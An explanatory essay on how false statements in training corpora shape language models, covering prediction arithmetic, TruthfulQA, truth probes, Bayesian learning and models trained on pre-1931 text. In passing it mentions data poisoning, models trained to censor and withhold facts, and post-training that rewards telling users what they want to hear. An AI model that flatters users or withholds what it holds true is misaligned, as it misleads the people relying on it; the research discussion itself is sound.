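# False Beliefs in Training Data: What They Do to Intelligent Systems and How Far Curation Helps

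## How a model learns from text that is partly false

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It gets nearly all of its abilities from its corpus, the text its developers train it on. For the largest models, the corpus includes much of the public internet, along with books, scientific papers and computer code. A good deal of this text is false, for reasons ranging from typos to deliberate deceit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that any such corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". People now use these models for medical questions, legal questions and scientific work, so it matters whether the models repeat the falsehoods in their answers, and whether the falsehoods distort the models' reasoning in places nobody thinks to check.

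### The stages of training

Developers start with pretraining, the stage that uses by far the most text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model is given the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model puts a high probability on "Louisiana" and next to none on "banana". The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this enough times produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text.

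Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. One kind is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It can turn a base model that only continues text into an assistant that replies. Another kind is reinforcement learning, which uses scores given to the model's output. In its best-known form, the model writes several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and takes over part of the work. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at "telling users what they want to hear", which is only sometimes the truth. For programming and mathematics, developers can replace the raters with a verifier, a check that does not depend on the corpus, such as a test that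 runs the program the model wrote.

### What prediction rewards

Pretraining has no such check. Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus name the capital of Australia, and that 70 of them have Sydney and 30 have Canberra. Call the probability that the model gives to Sydney q, and let Canberra have the rest. The penalty for each document is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word actually printed there, so the average penalty over the 100 documents is

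−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The penalty is smallest where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q), at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A model that had worked out the right answer and put 0.99 on Canberra would incur a penalty of about 3.23, and further training on these documents would push it back towards q = 0.7. The arithmetic would be the same if the two cities were swapped, because the formula doesn't depend on which city is the capital.

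Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found something close to this in practice. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems, with half of the worked solutions following a single false rule. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solutions ended up with between 49 and 51 percent of the probability, measured against the solutions that the false rule produces. (Errors that follow no rule gave a different result.)

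The example needs two qualifications. First, how often the error appears in the output depends on how the software chooses words from the model's probabilities. Software that samples from them will print Sydney about seven times in ten, matching the 70 percent majority in the corpus, while software that always chooses the most likely word will print it every time.

The model predicts each word from the text before it. If the 70 documents are forum posts and the 30 are encyclopaedia entries, a model can lower its penalty by giving Canberra a high probability after an encyclopaedic opening and Sydney a high one after a chatty opening. The figure of 0.7 holds only when the preceding text doesn't distinguish the two groups. If a base model already continues careful text correctly, post-training may not need to teach it the capital of Australia again. Training it to answer in the style of an encyclopaedia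 may be enough.

### Kinds of false text

Honest mistakes are the simplest case, and they appear even in official sources. *Government websites are loaded with misinformation*, an article in Government Executive by Fordham law professor Janet Freilich, gives examples. Patents were the largest single source in C4, a Google text collection that developers have used to train many models. Almost a quarter of American life-science patents include fictional experiments, which readers often mistake for real ones. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes pollution figures that companies report about themselves, and a government watchdog found frequent errors in them. A filter that kept official websites and removed anonymous message boards, which C4 also included, would keep both the patents and the pollution figures.

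Outdated knowledge was correct when someone wrote it down. A corpus that spans thirty years will name several people as the prime minister of the same country. *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a study of such changing facts, starts from the expectation that a model will then spread its probability over several competing answers, as in the 70/30 example. A model can often use dates in the text to sort these answers out, which it can't do with most mistakes.

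Fiction and reported speech are different, because a model can learn useful things from their false sentences. To predict the next line of a detective novel, a model has to track what each character knows and anticipate how a frightened person is likely to behave, and both skills carry over to text about real people. The sentence "Ptolemy taught that the Sun circles the Earth" is true but contains a false clause, and a model that had never seen that clause could not explain what Ptolemy got wrong. Pages that debunk a myth have to state it, so deleting every false sentence from a corpus would also remove most of the corrections. The danger with fiction and quotation is that a model treats a claim made in a story or a quotation as fact.

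Propaganda has no such frame, because its writers want readers to take it as fact. They also repeat the same story in many places, which raises a claim's probability under the prediction objective. Some propaganda spreads through trusted channels. Freilich cites evidence that opponents of vaccination deliberately submit side-effect reports to a federal database that accepts them from anyone, so that they can quote the database later. Propagandists aim to influence people, and any effect on a model is a by-product. In data poisoning, by contrast, someone places false or harmful material where developers will collect it in order to change the resulting model.

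### Popular misconceptions and TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known early test of what models pick up from false text, distinguished two reasons for a wrong answer. One is that the model has not learned its training text well enough, as when the language model GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. The other is that the model has learned the text well enough to repeat its false claims, which is arguably why GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. Lin and colleagues called answers of this second kind imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that are likely under the distribution of the training text.

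"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" used 817 questions to elicit false answers that models learn from human text, on health, law, conspiracy theories, superstition and other topics. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a human with internet access. GPT-3 also presented fiction as fact when asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, naming the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction.

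The benchmark became famous because larger models generally did worse on it than smaller ones in the same family. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. We would expect this from the arithmetic on the previous pages if larger models fit the corpus more closely. The design may have been flawed, because Lin and colleagues used the largest GPT-3 to filter some of the questions and so partly selected for its weaknesses. But the larger models did better on control questions that had the same form and touched no misconception, which is evidence that the phrasing alone did not cause their errors.

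Those results are now out of date. In 2025 the TruthfulQA team released a version in which the model chooses between one right and one wrong answer. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, probably came close to human performance. It also found that the effect of size had reversed, with more capable models now tending to score higher. This seemed to hold even for base models, though post-training added a substantial further gain. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes contemporary models as approaching the human baseline on the two-answer version. Small models can still do poorly. In *TriEval* (2026), which used only 30 of the questions, Llama 3 8B got 12 right and Mistral 7B got 19, and widely repeated cultural myths caused the most trouble.

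These scores are somewhat inflated. Namjoo and colleagues built a classifier that picked out the correct answer with 68.9 percent accuracy without seeing the questions, using only six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. Negations are a useful clue because the right answer in a test about myths is often "no". The questions have also been on the internet since 2021, so later models could have seen them during pretraining. The reversal for base models is still interesting, because these models are still trained to predict text. Larger models may be better at recognizing which kinds of document lead up to a true answer. Cleaner corpora would also explain the reversal, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

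### Three things that "false belief" can mean

When people say that a model has a false belief, they may mean that its training corpus contains a false claim, that the model repeats the claim, or that the model represents the claim as true and uses it to work out other answers. A TruthfulQA score measures only the second of these. Every large model's corpus contains the claim that the Earth is flat, but hardly any of these models repeat it when asked an ordinary question about geography.

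A model may also repeat a claim that it does not represent as true. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) study the Chinese Qwen3 models, whose developers train them to censor politically sensitive topics, and which frequently produce falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests or the Falun Gong movement. One cannot tell from the answers alone whether such a model has the facts wrong or has learned to withhold them. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* makes the same distinction between accuracy, which means getting the facts right, and honesty, which means stating what one holds to be true. It reports that larger models are not necessarily more honest.

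### Truth probes

Researchers use truth probes to examine a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a sentence. The researchers feed in hundreds of statements that they know to be true or false, record the activations h at the last token of each, and fit a list of weights w so that σ(w·h) is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The logistic function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The researchers then apply the same weights to new statements. If the probe still separates true from false, the activations carry information about truth that does not depend on what the model goes on to write.

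Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used such probes on models playing historical figures. For each figure, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers in character, after which it answered questions about its identity in character 98 percent of the time. They scaled the probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. False claims that the figure would have accepted, such as the belief in Darwin's time that an aether carries light waves, rose by only 0.05. The training had taught the model to speak in character but had hardly changed its internal representation of these claims. They scored 0.43 after the training, well above the average false statement, but most of that score was present before it. The model may have picked them up from old books that assert them, or the probe may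 be less accurate on such sentences.

Probes have known weaknesses. Herrmann and Levinstein report that probes trained on plain statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" fell from over 80 percent accuracy to between 40 and 60 percent once the test included sentences with "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced part of this to the choice of layer. In the early layers of one model, a probe trained on affirmative sentences got the negated ones almost exactly backwards, but the problem disappeared from the middle layers on. They also found that probes work well for recalled facts and much less well when the model has to count or calculate. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against reading a probe score of 0.7 as a belief held with 70 percent confidence.

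The most important weakness of probes for the study of false training data is that researchers train them on settled facts, which most people accept and many documents repeat. A probe could learn to detect whether a claim is widely asserted, rather than whether it is true, and still pass every test as a detector of truth. It would then mark a popular misconception as true regardless of how the model treated it.

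### Whether to call it belief

Some philosophers and computer scientists object to using the word "belief" for language models at all, because a language model only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them leave descendants. In the same way, a model might keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025) both argue that models represent features of the world. Many accounts of belief require such representation, but it is not enough for belief.

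Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for whether a model's internal state counts as a belief. The state should be accurate where the model would be expected to know the facts, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. Most probe studies check accuracy and part of coherence. Use is harder to show because researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the answers change accordingly.

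Others judge belief only by behaviour, holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts what the system does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this without looking inside the models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three fields, for example patients who might need a test for kidney disease, and asked for 16 different responses to each case: probabilities, decisions and bets at stated odds. From some of the responses they inferred a single number, the supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Describing models as having beliefs therefore works better as the models improve, at least for questions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder leave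 open whether predictability is all there is to belief.

Even on the behavioural view, a single answer is weak evidence that a model holds a false belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily modifies what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. The evidence is better if the model maintains the claim when challenged and uses it to reach conclusions that nobody asked about. Researchers have begun to measure both by implanting false claims in models.

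## Whether intelligence corrects false beliefs: the arguments

Adam Mastroianni, a psychologist who writes the newsletter Experimental History, imagines a brilliant AI in ancient Greece. Its builders feed it all human knowledge and ask it how to land on the moon. It replies that nobody can, because "the moon is a god floating in the sky". Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes the passage to support the claim that a language model can't describe a future scientific breakthrough and can, at best, repeat or combine predictions that researchers have already written down.

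Ancient Greece is a worse example than it looks, because by the third century BC a capable reader of the Greek corpus would have had good reasons to doubt that the moon was a god. Anaxagoras had taught that the moon is made of earth and shines by reflected sunlight, and Aristarchus had used the Earth's shadow in lunar eclipses to estimate that the moon is about a third as wide as the Earth. Whether an AI trained on that corpus would have come to doubt the moon's divinity, and whether it would have told anyone, depends on what intelligence is and on what the AI's training rewards.

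### What intelligence is

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a widely used definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Intelligence, on their account, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their mathematical version gives each agent π a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, scaled to be at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence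 and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A preference for simplicity can favour a false account, as we will see below.

The formula has no term for belief. A false belief lowers the score only if it reduces the agent's reward, and many don't. For example, navigators can find their position at sea by treating the stars as points on a sphere around the Earth. True beliefs help with most goals, so a high score is some evidence that an agent tends to form them. But the score is an average across environments, so an agent with a high score can still be wrong about the environment it is actually in if its observations there mislead it.

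A base model's environment is text, and it is rewarded for predicting the next token. A model that could continue any Greek hymn to the moon goddess perfectly would fully meet that objective.

### Two arguments

"Garbage in, garbage out" is a twentieth-century programmers' slogan for an older idea. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, recalled in *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864) that people had twice asked him, "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews, the questioners were members of Parliament. Babbage could not understand what confusion had led them to ask. Applied to language models, the argument runs:

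1. A model's beliefs come only from its training data.
2. Nothing in training marks the false statements in the data as false.
3. Therefore the model can be no more correct than its data.

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, set a version of this argument in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. In a passage quoted by the Vatican Observatory, they imagine a language model trained on the texts of the day. They expect it would have been more likely to produce support for the astronomer Tycho Brahe's astrology than for Galileo's case that the Earth moves, because such a model relies on how often people assert a claim to determine whether it is true.

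The opposing argument, which we can call the self-correction argument, has more steps:

1. A falsehood clashes with other things in the data.
2. A capable learner notices the clash.
3. The learner resolves the clash in favour of the truth.
4. The learner acts on the result, in what it says and in what it goes on to infer.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a strong claim about how much a mind could infer from little data. In his short story *That Alien Message*, astronomers in a world with an average IQ of 140 see the stars begin to change in brightness. The world's inhabitants treat the changes as a message and learn an enormous amount from it. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. If a mind could infer that much from three frames, a few false sentences among trillions of true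 ones should hardly mislead it.

### Whether a model can be more correct than its data

"Garbage in, garbage out" is false as a general rule. Suppose that 100 people measure a table and each is off by about 10 centimetres, some too high and some too low. The average of their measurements will be off by only about 1 centimetre, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements when the individual errors are independent. The average is therefore more accurate than nearly every individual measurement. But if everyone had used the same stretched tape, the average would keep the tape's error no matter how many people measured.

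Corpora contain both scattered and consistent errors. Scattered errors have no common pattern, like typing mistakes made by many different people. Consistent errors follow the same rule or fit the same story, so they support each other. *Pray-Mister-Babbage problems* (2018), a programmer's blog post, points out that error-correcting codes and spell-checkers exist to get right answers from wrong input. The simplest such code sends every bit three times and takes the majority. This corrects an error in any one copy but fails when the same fault flips two of the three.

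A corpus contains clues about which statements are false, so the premise that nothing marks them is also too strong. Nobody labels the statements one by one, but there are retraction notices, corrections and dates, and careless writing is often inaccurate. A learner can pick up these clues from prediction alone. But the clues are also text, and they can mislead. A propagandist can write a convincing debunking of something true, and in 1633 the texts with the usual signs of reliability, such as learned authors and official approval, mostly contradicted Galileo.

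The evidence in 1633 was also less one-sided than the story suggests. Galileo had seen that Venus goes through phases like the moon's, which ruled out Ptolemy's system but not Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. If the Earth moved, the nearer stars should have appeared to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers did not measure such a shift until 1838. So a model could have sided against Galileo by weighing the evidence well, without counting mentions.

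*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* treats the example as an objection to any system that proportions its beliefs to the evidence, because such a system can't believe something before the evidence supports it. That seems right, but the objection is weaker than it sounds. Most people who believe something before the evidence supports it turn out to be wrong, and we remember the exceptions, such as Galileo.

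The argument assumes that beliefs come only from data. A model can draw conclusions that no document states, as Aristarchus did from eclipses, but those conclusions still depend on the data. The argument therefore supports only a narrower claim than the slogan, which is that a learner can't choose between two accounts of the world that fit all its observations equally well unless it favoured one to begin with.

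### What a clash shows

The self-correction argument starts from the claim that falsehoods clash with other data, which is truer of some falsehoods than others. A wrong size for the moon conflicts with records of eclipses, but a wrong birth date for an obscure medieval monk may not conflict with any other data.

Capable systems can probably notice many of the contradictions that do exist. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) considers it plausible that an AI searching the physics literature of Einstein's day would have flagged the contradiction between Maxwell's equations, in which light has a constant speed, and Newton's absolute time. But Zahavy stresses that finding an error is different from working out how to correct it.

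The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why a failed prediction does not show which belief is false. A theory T yields a prediction only together with further assumptions A, such as those about the instruments or about which bodies are present. If the prediction fails, it follows only that T and A are not both true. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point in 1951 to all our knowledge, arguing that we can keep any statement if we are willing to change enough of the others. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that more than one account fits the evidence.

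Astronomers have explained two planets' unexpected orbits by proposing unseen planets, and the two explanations were equally reasonable until someone looked through a telescope. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. Astronomers in Berlin pointed a telescope there in 1846 and found Neptune. Mercury was also straying, and astronomers attributed this to an unseen planet near the Sun, which they called Vulcan. But Vulcan doesn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915.

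Zahavy thinks that an AI built to find the most compact account of the data would, like human astronomers, have explained Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, Vulcan, because one extra planet is a smaller addition than a new geometry of space. That is plausible in the short run. Zahavy also concludes that language models are structurally incapable of inventing the axioms of a new theory. The Mercury case doesn't support this much larger claim, because humans still developed relativity after astronomers had believed in Vulcan.

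In some cases a false belief doesn't conflict with the known data. When experiments failed to detect the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shorten by just enough to hide it. Einstein's special relativity did without the ether. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, both theories at first explained the known data about equally well, and Einstein's was accepted because it later proved more fruitful.

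Accurate data can also lead a learner to a false theory. Philosophy News describes researchers who gave a machine learning algorithm measurements of falling bodies and found that it would arrive at something like Aristotle's theory that heavier objects fall faster, as they often do in air. To get from there to Galileo's law, the learner has to treat air resistance as a separate effect, which isn't labelled in the measurements.

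### How much three frames can show

Yudkowsky's apple is a good test of the claim that intelligence can make up for scarce data. From three frames at equal intervals Δt, a learner can read three heights and calculate one acceleration:

a = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / Δt²

In webcam footage at 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimetres farther in each interval between frames than in the one before. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, which would change this figure by less than the width of an atom, too little for any webcam to register. Three frames therefore can't distinguish general relativity from Newton's theory, or Newton's theory from the simple rule that things near the ground accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared.

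The blogger titotal quotes the full passage in a critical investigation of the claim, and it is a weaker claim than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". That is a claim about which ideas a superintelligence would think of. It could well be true, since the equations are short and a very fast mind could run through many short equations, but it gives no reason to expect that the mind would believe the right one. The pictures of the apple also differ from a corpus because gravity itself produced the motion they show, while sentences about the moon come from people and include their mistakes.

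### Where an ideal learner ends up

Statisticians have studied what happens to a learner that reasons perfectly. Such a learner starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence, and updates it by Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

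The most encouraging result is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains it using two learners who have different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. Let Q be one learner's probabilities and P the other's, and suppose that P gives positive probability to every event that Q does. Then, with probability 1 under Q, the learners' forecasts merge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. If Q is the true process, P's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

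The theorem holds only if the learner has not ruled out the truth in advance. It also covers only forecasts of future observations, and a language model in pretraining observes text. Given enough text, an ideal learner would assign the right probability to every sentence that people are likely to write about the moon, but it could still be wrong about the moon where the facts do not affect what people write.

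Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined what happens when all the learner's hypotheses may be false. The learner's belief then ends up confined to a certain set of hypotheses. If that set contains more than one, the learner may never settle on one of them.

Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair but the learner considers only two possibilities: that the chance of heads is 3/4, or that it is 1/4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 1,000 tosses with 510 heads, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are 3²⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, in favour of 3/4. A later run of tails will swing the odds just as far the other way. The learner makes no mistake in its reasoning, yet it is nearly always close to certain of something false. Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue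 that a learner in Berk's setting can sometimes gain by departing from Bayes' rule.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed which hypotheses attract the belief. Under certain conditions, it gathers around those that come closest to P₀, the actual distribution of the data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P₀‖P) = Σ P₀(x) · ln(P₀(x)/P(x))

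In the example of Australia's capital, the model that put 0.99 on Canberra incurred a penalty 2.62 above the smallest possible one. That gap is the model's divergence from the corpus. So an ideal learner of text tends toward the best available predictor of the text, and this model is far from that predictor even though it gives the right capital.

### A city in the wrong place

Suppose that a corpus places Wichita, Kansas, two degrees of longitude (about 176 kilometres) too far west. Someone has changed every mention of the city to match, including its coordinates, road distances, flight times and sunset times. One hypothesis, the plain one, is that Wichita lies at 99.3° west and the documents are accurate. The other, the shifted one, is that Wichita lies at 97.3° west, its real position, and every document is off by two degrees.

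Both hypotheses predict the same words, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the learner starts at 999 to 1 in favour of accurate documents, those odds will be the same after it has read a billion of them. More intelligence doesn't help, because a cleverer learner might think of the shifted hypothesis sooner, but it would also think of a shift to the north, a shift of three degrees and any number of others that fit equally well. Occam's razor makes things worse, since a world with accurate documents is simpler to describe than one with a hidden shift. Even AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would keep its prior odds.

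Few real falsehoods are this thorough. If the forger had overlooked one table of sunset times, the ratio would no longer be 1, and the learner would have the kind of evidence the self-correction argument needs. But Duhem's problem would still apply, because a mistake in that table would also explain the clash well. The learner would need several such discrepancies, from sources unlikely to share a mistake, before the shifted hypothesis became more probable.

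An observation from outside the corpus works much faster. Let somebody in Wichita write down the moment when the Sun is highest. The Earth turns one degree in four minutes, so the plain hypothesis puts that moment eight minutes later than the shifted one does. Suppose that such readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two minutes, and that this one falls exactly where the shifted hypothesis predicts. The likelihood ratio in favour of the shifted hypothesis is

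e^(8²/(2 × 2²)) = e⁸ ≈ 2,981.

The sundial reading moves the odds from 999 to 1 against the truth to about 3 to 1 in its favour. A second, independent reading with the same result would bring them to about 8,900 to 1. A billion documents could not have shifted the odds this far. However, the readings have to reach the learner by a route that the forger doesn't control. If someone wrote them up and the forger altered the write-up before training, the likelihood ratio would go back to 1.

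### Acting on the result

A learner that has worked out the truth may still not state it. Even if a base model inferred Wichita's real longitude, pretraining would push it back towards the false one, as with Canberra. Mastroianni's Greek AI might likewise have combined the ideas of Aristarchus and Anaxagoras and still answered that the moon is a god, because a Greek text would most likely continue that way. To get the better answer, developers would have to reward true answers in post-training, which requires some way to recognize them.

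An agent that acts in the world, as Legg and Hutter's agents do, has an advantage over one that only reads, because it can check its beliefs by looking. It also has the strongest incentive to correct them, since it loses reward when it acts on a false belief about where something is. But a false belief can also stop an agent from looking. Another of Mastroianni's essays, *Declining trust in Zeus is a technology*, gives a historical example. People have had dice and coins for thousands of years, but the randomized trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, became common only after the British Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948. Mastroianni's explanation is that people who believed the gods decided how a coin fell could not use it to form two comparable groups.

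That can't be the whole explanation, since belief in divine coin tosses faded long before 1948 and Mastroianni calls its decline only the first of many steps. The mechanism could still affect an artificial learner. If the forger's corpus also claimed that sundials in Kansas run eight minutes fast, the learner would explain away the sundial readings that could have corrected it.

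## Models trained on the science of an earlier age

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by training an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (HotNews.ro, *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*, 2026). He said that current systems do not produce hypotheses of that calibre. Hassabis was still proposing the test later that year, when he shortened his AGI forecast from 5–8 years to 2–3 (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026).

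Past ages left real corpora in which nearly every author sincerely held the same false belief. Researchers have begun to train language models on them, using only text written before a chosen year. These vintage models are the nearest thing to a real test of whether a learner can get past the false beliefs of everyone it reads, since nobody has forged a whole corpus that puts Wichita in the wrong place.

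### Objections to the 1911 test

The test is easier than it sounds, because a corpus that runs to the end of 1911 would already contain the starting point of general relativity. Einstein realized in 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, and in 1911 he used the idea to calculate how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. His published figure was half the correct one, so the corpus would also contain that error.

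Zahavy argues that language models cannot invent the axioms of a new theory. Newton's physics left almost no prediction errors for a model to learn from. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy nevertheless expects a language model could derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. On this view, the hard step was imagining the falling observer. But Einstein did that in 1907, four years before the cutoff, so a model could pass the 1911 test without taking the step that Zahavy considers impossible for it.

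*AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), written by a physicist for Science 2.0, raises a different objection. A valid proof settles a question in mathematics, but a theory of gravity also has to agree with observations, including ones that nobody has made yet. A system limited to the knowledge of 1911 could check its theory against Mercury's orbit, which differed from Newton's prediction by about 43 arcseconds per century, but not against the bending of starlight, which astronomers first measured in 1919. Even if it wrote down the right equations, it would have limited grounds for believing them, and the examiners would recognize them as right only because they know the later results.

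Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing models on a discovery too recent to be in their training data. This wouldn't require an old corpus, but each discovery would work as a test only until newer models were trained on text about it.

Telling an existing model that the year is 1911 is easier than training a new one, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a review of work with historical models, warns that this does not reliably remove later knowledge. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an idea of how much that knowledge can help. It presented a modern model of 20 billion parameters with five pairs of rival explanations, three of them historical, and asked which member of each pair reinterpreted the evidence. The model chose correctly in 87 percent of 60 trials when the names were left in, and in 48 percent, no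 better than chance, when neutral labels replaced them. The exception was relativity against Lorentz's ether, which the model got right every time even without names, because the formula gave the answer away. A modern model that seemed to derive relativity might likewise only have recognized it.

### What a model can learn from old books

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest vintage models. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its output mostly reflects the views of that period. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports its predictions that a second world war is unlikely and that steamships will take ten days between London and New York in 2026. Fast liners already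 crossed the Atlantic in about five days in 1930, so the steamship prediction was out of date even then. The corpus contains the beliefs of many decades, and the model's output doesn't always reflect the latest ones.

To measure the effect of the old corpus, Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language understanding and on tasks with numbers, but worse on tests of knowledge. Some questions on those tests were about things nobody could have known in 1930, and leaving them out roughly halved the gap.

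Talkie could even write a little Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. The researchers showed it a few sample programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved only problems that had one-line answers or needed a small change to a sample. In its best solution, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. A one-character change, with 100 attempts allowed, is weak evidence for that, although vintage models do slowly improve on the test as they get larger.

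Models trained on old text also have trouble with the wording of modern tests. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They compared it with other models on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. They first removed scenes that required later knowledge, then had a modern AI model rewrite many of the remaining scenes in the prose of the 1800s. For example, baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 25.

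| Model | Newest text | Parameters | Modern wording | Period wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 66.2 | 54.0 |

The rewriting cut Qwen's lead over Talkie from 15 points to less than 2. Qwen is less than a third of Talkie's size, so the two are not equally efficient learners, but much of the difference between them on the original test had to do with style. On a harder test of school science, Luo and colleagues see signs of reasoning in TypewriterLM's score of 27.9 percent, close to GPT-2 XL's 28.2. Most questions on this test also have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and both results are too close to that to be good evidence of either model's ability.

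A model can thus learn ordinary skills from a corpus whose science is a century old. It can do so because the skills in these tests hardly depend on the false beliefs. Most geologists in 1930 thought the continents stayed in place, but a model that has learned this belief can still predict what a person baking biscuits will do next.

### What happens to the old theories

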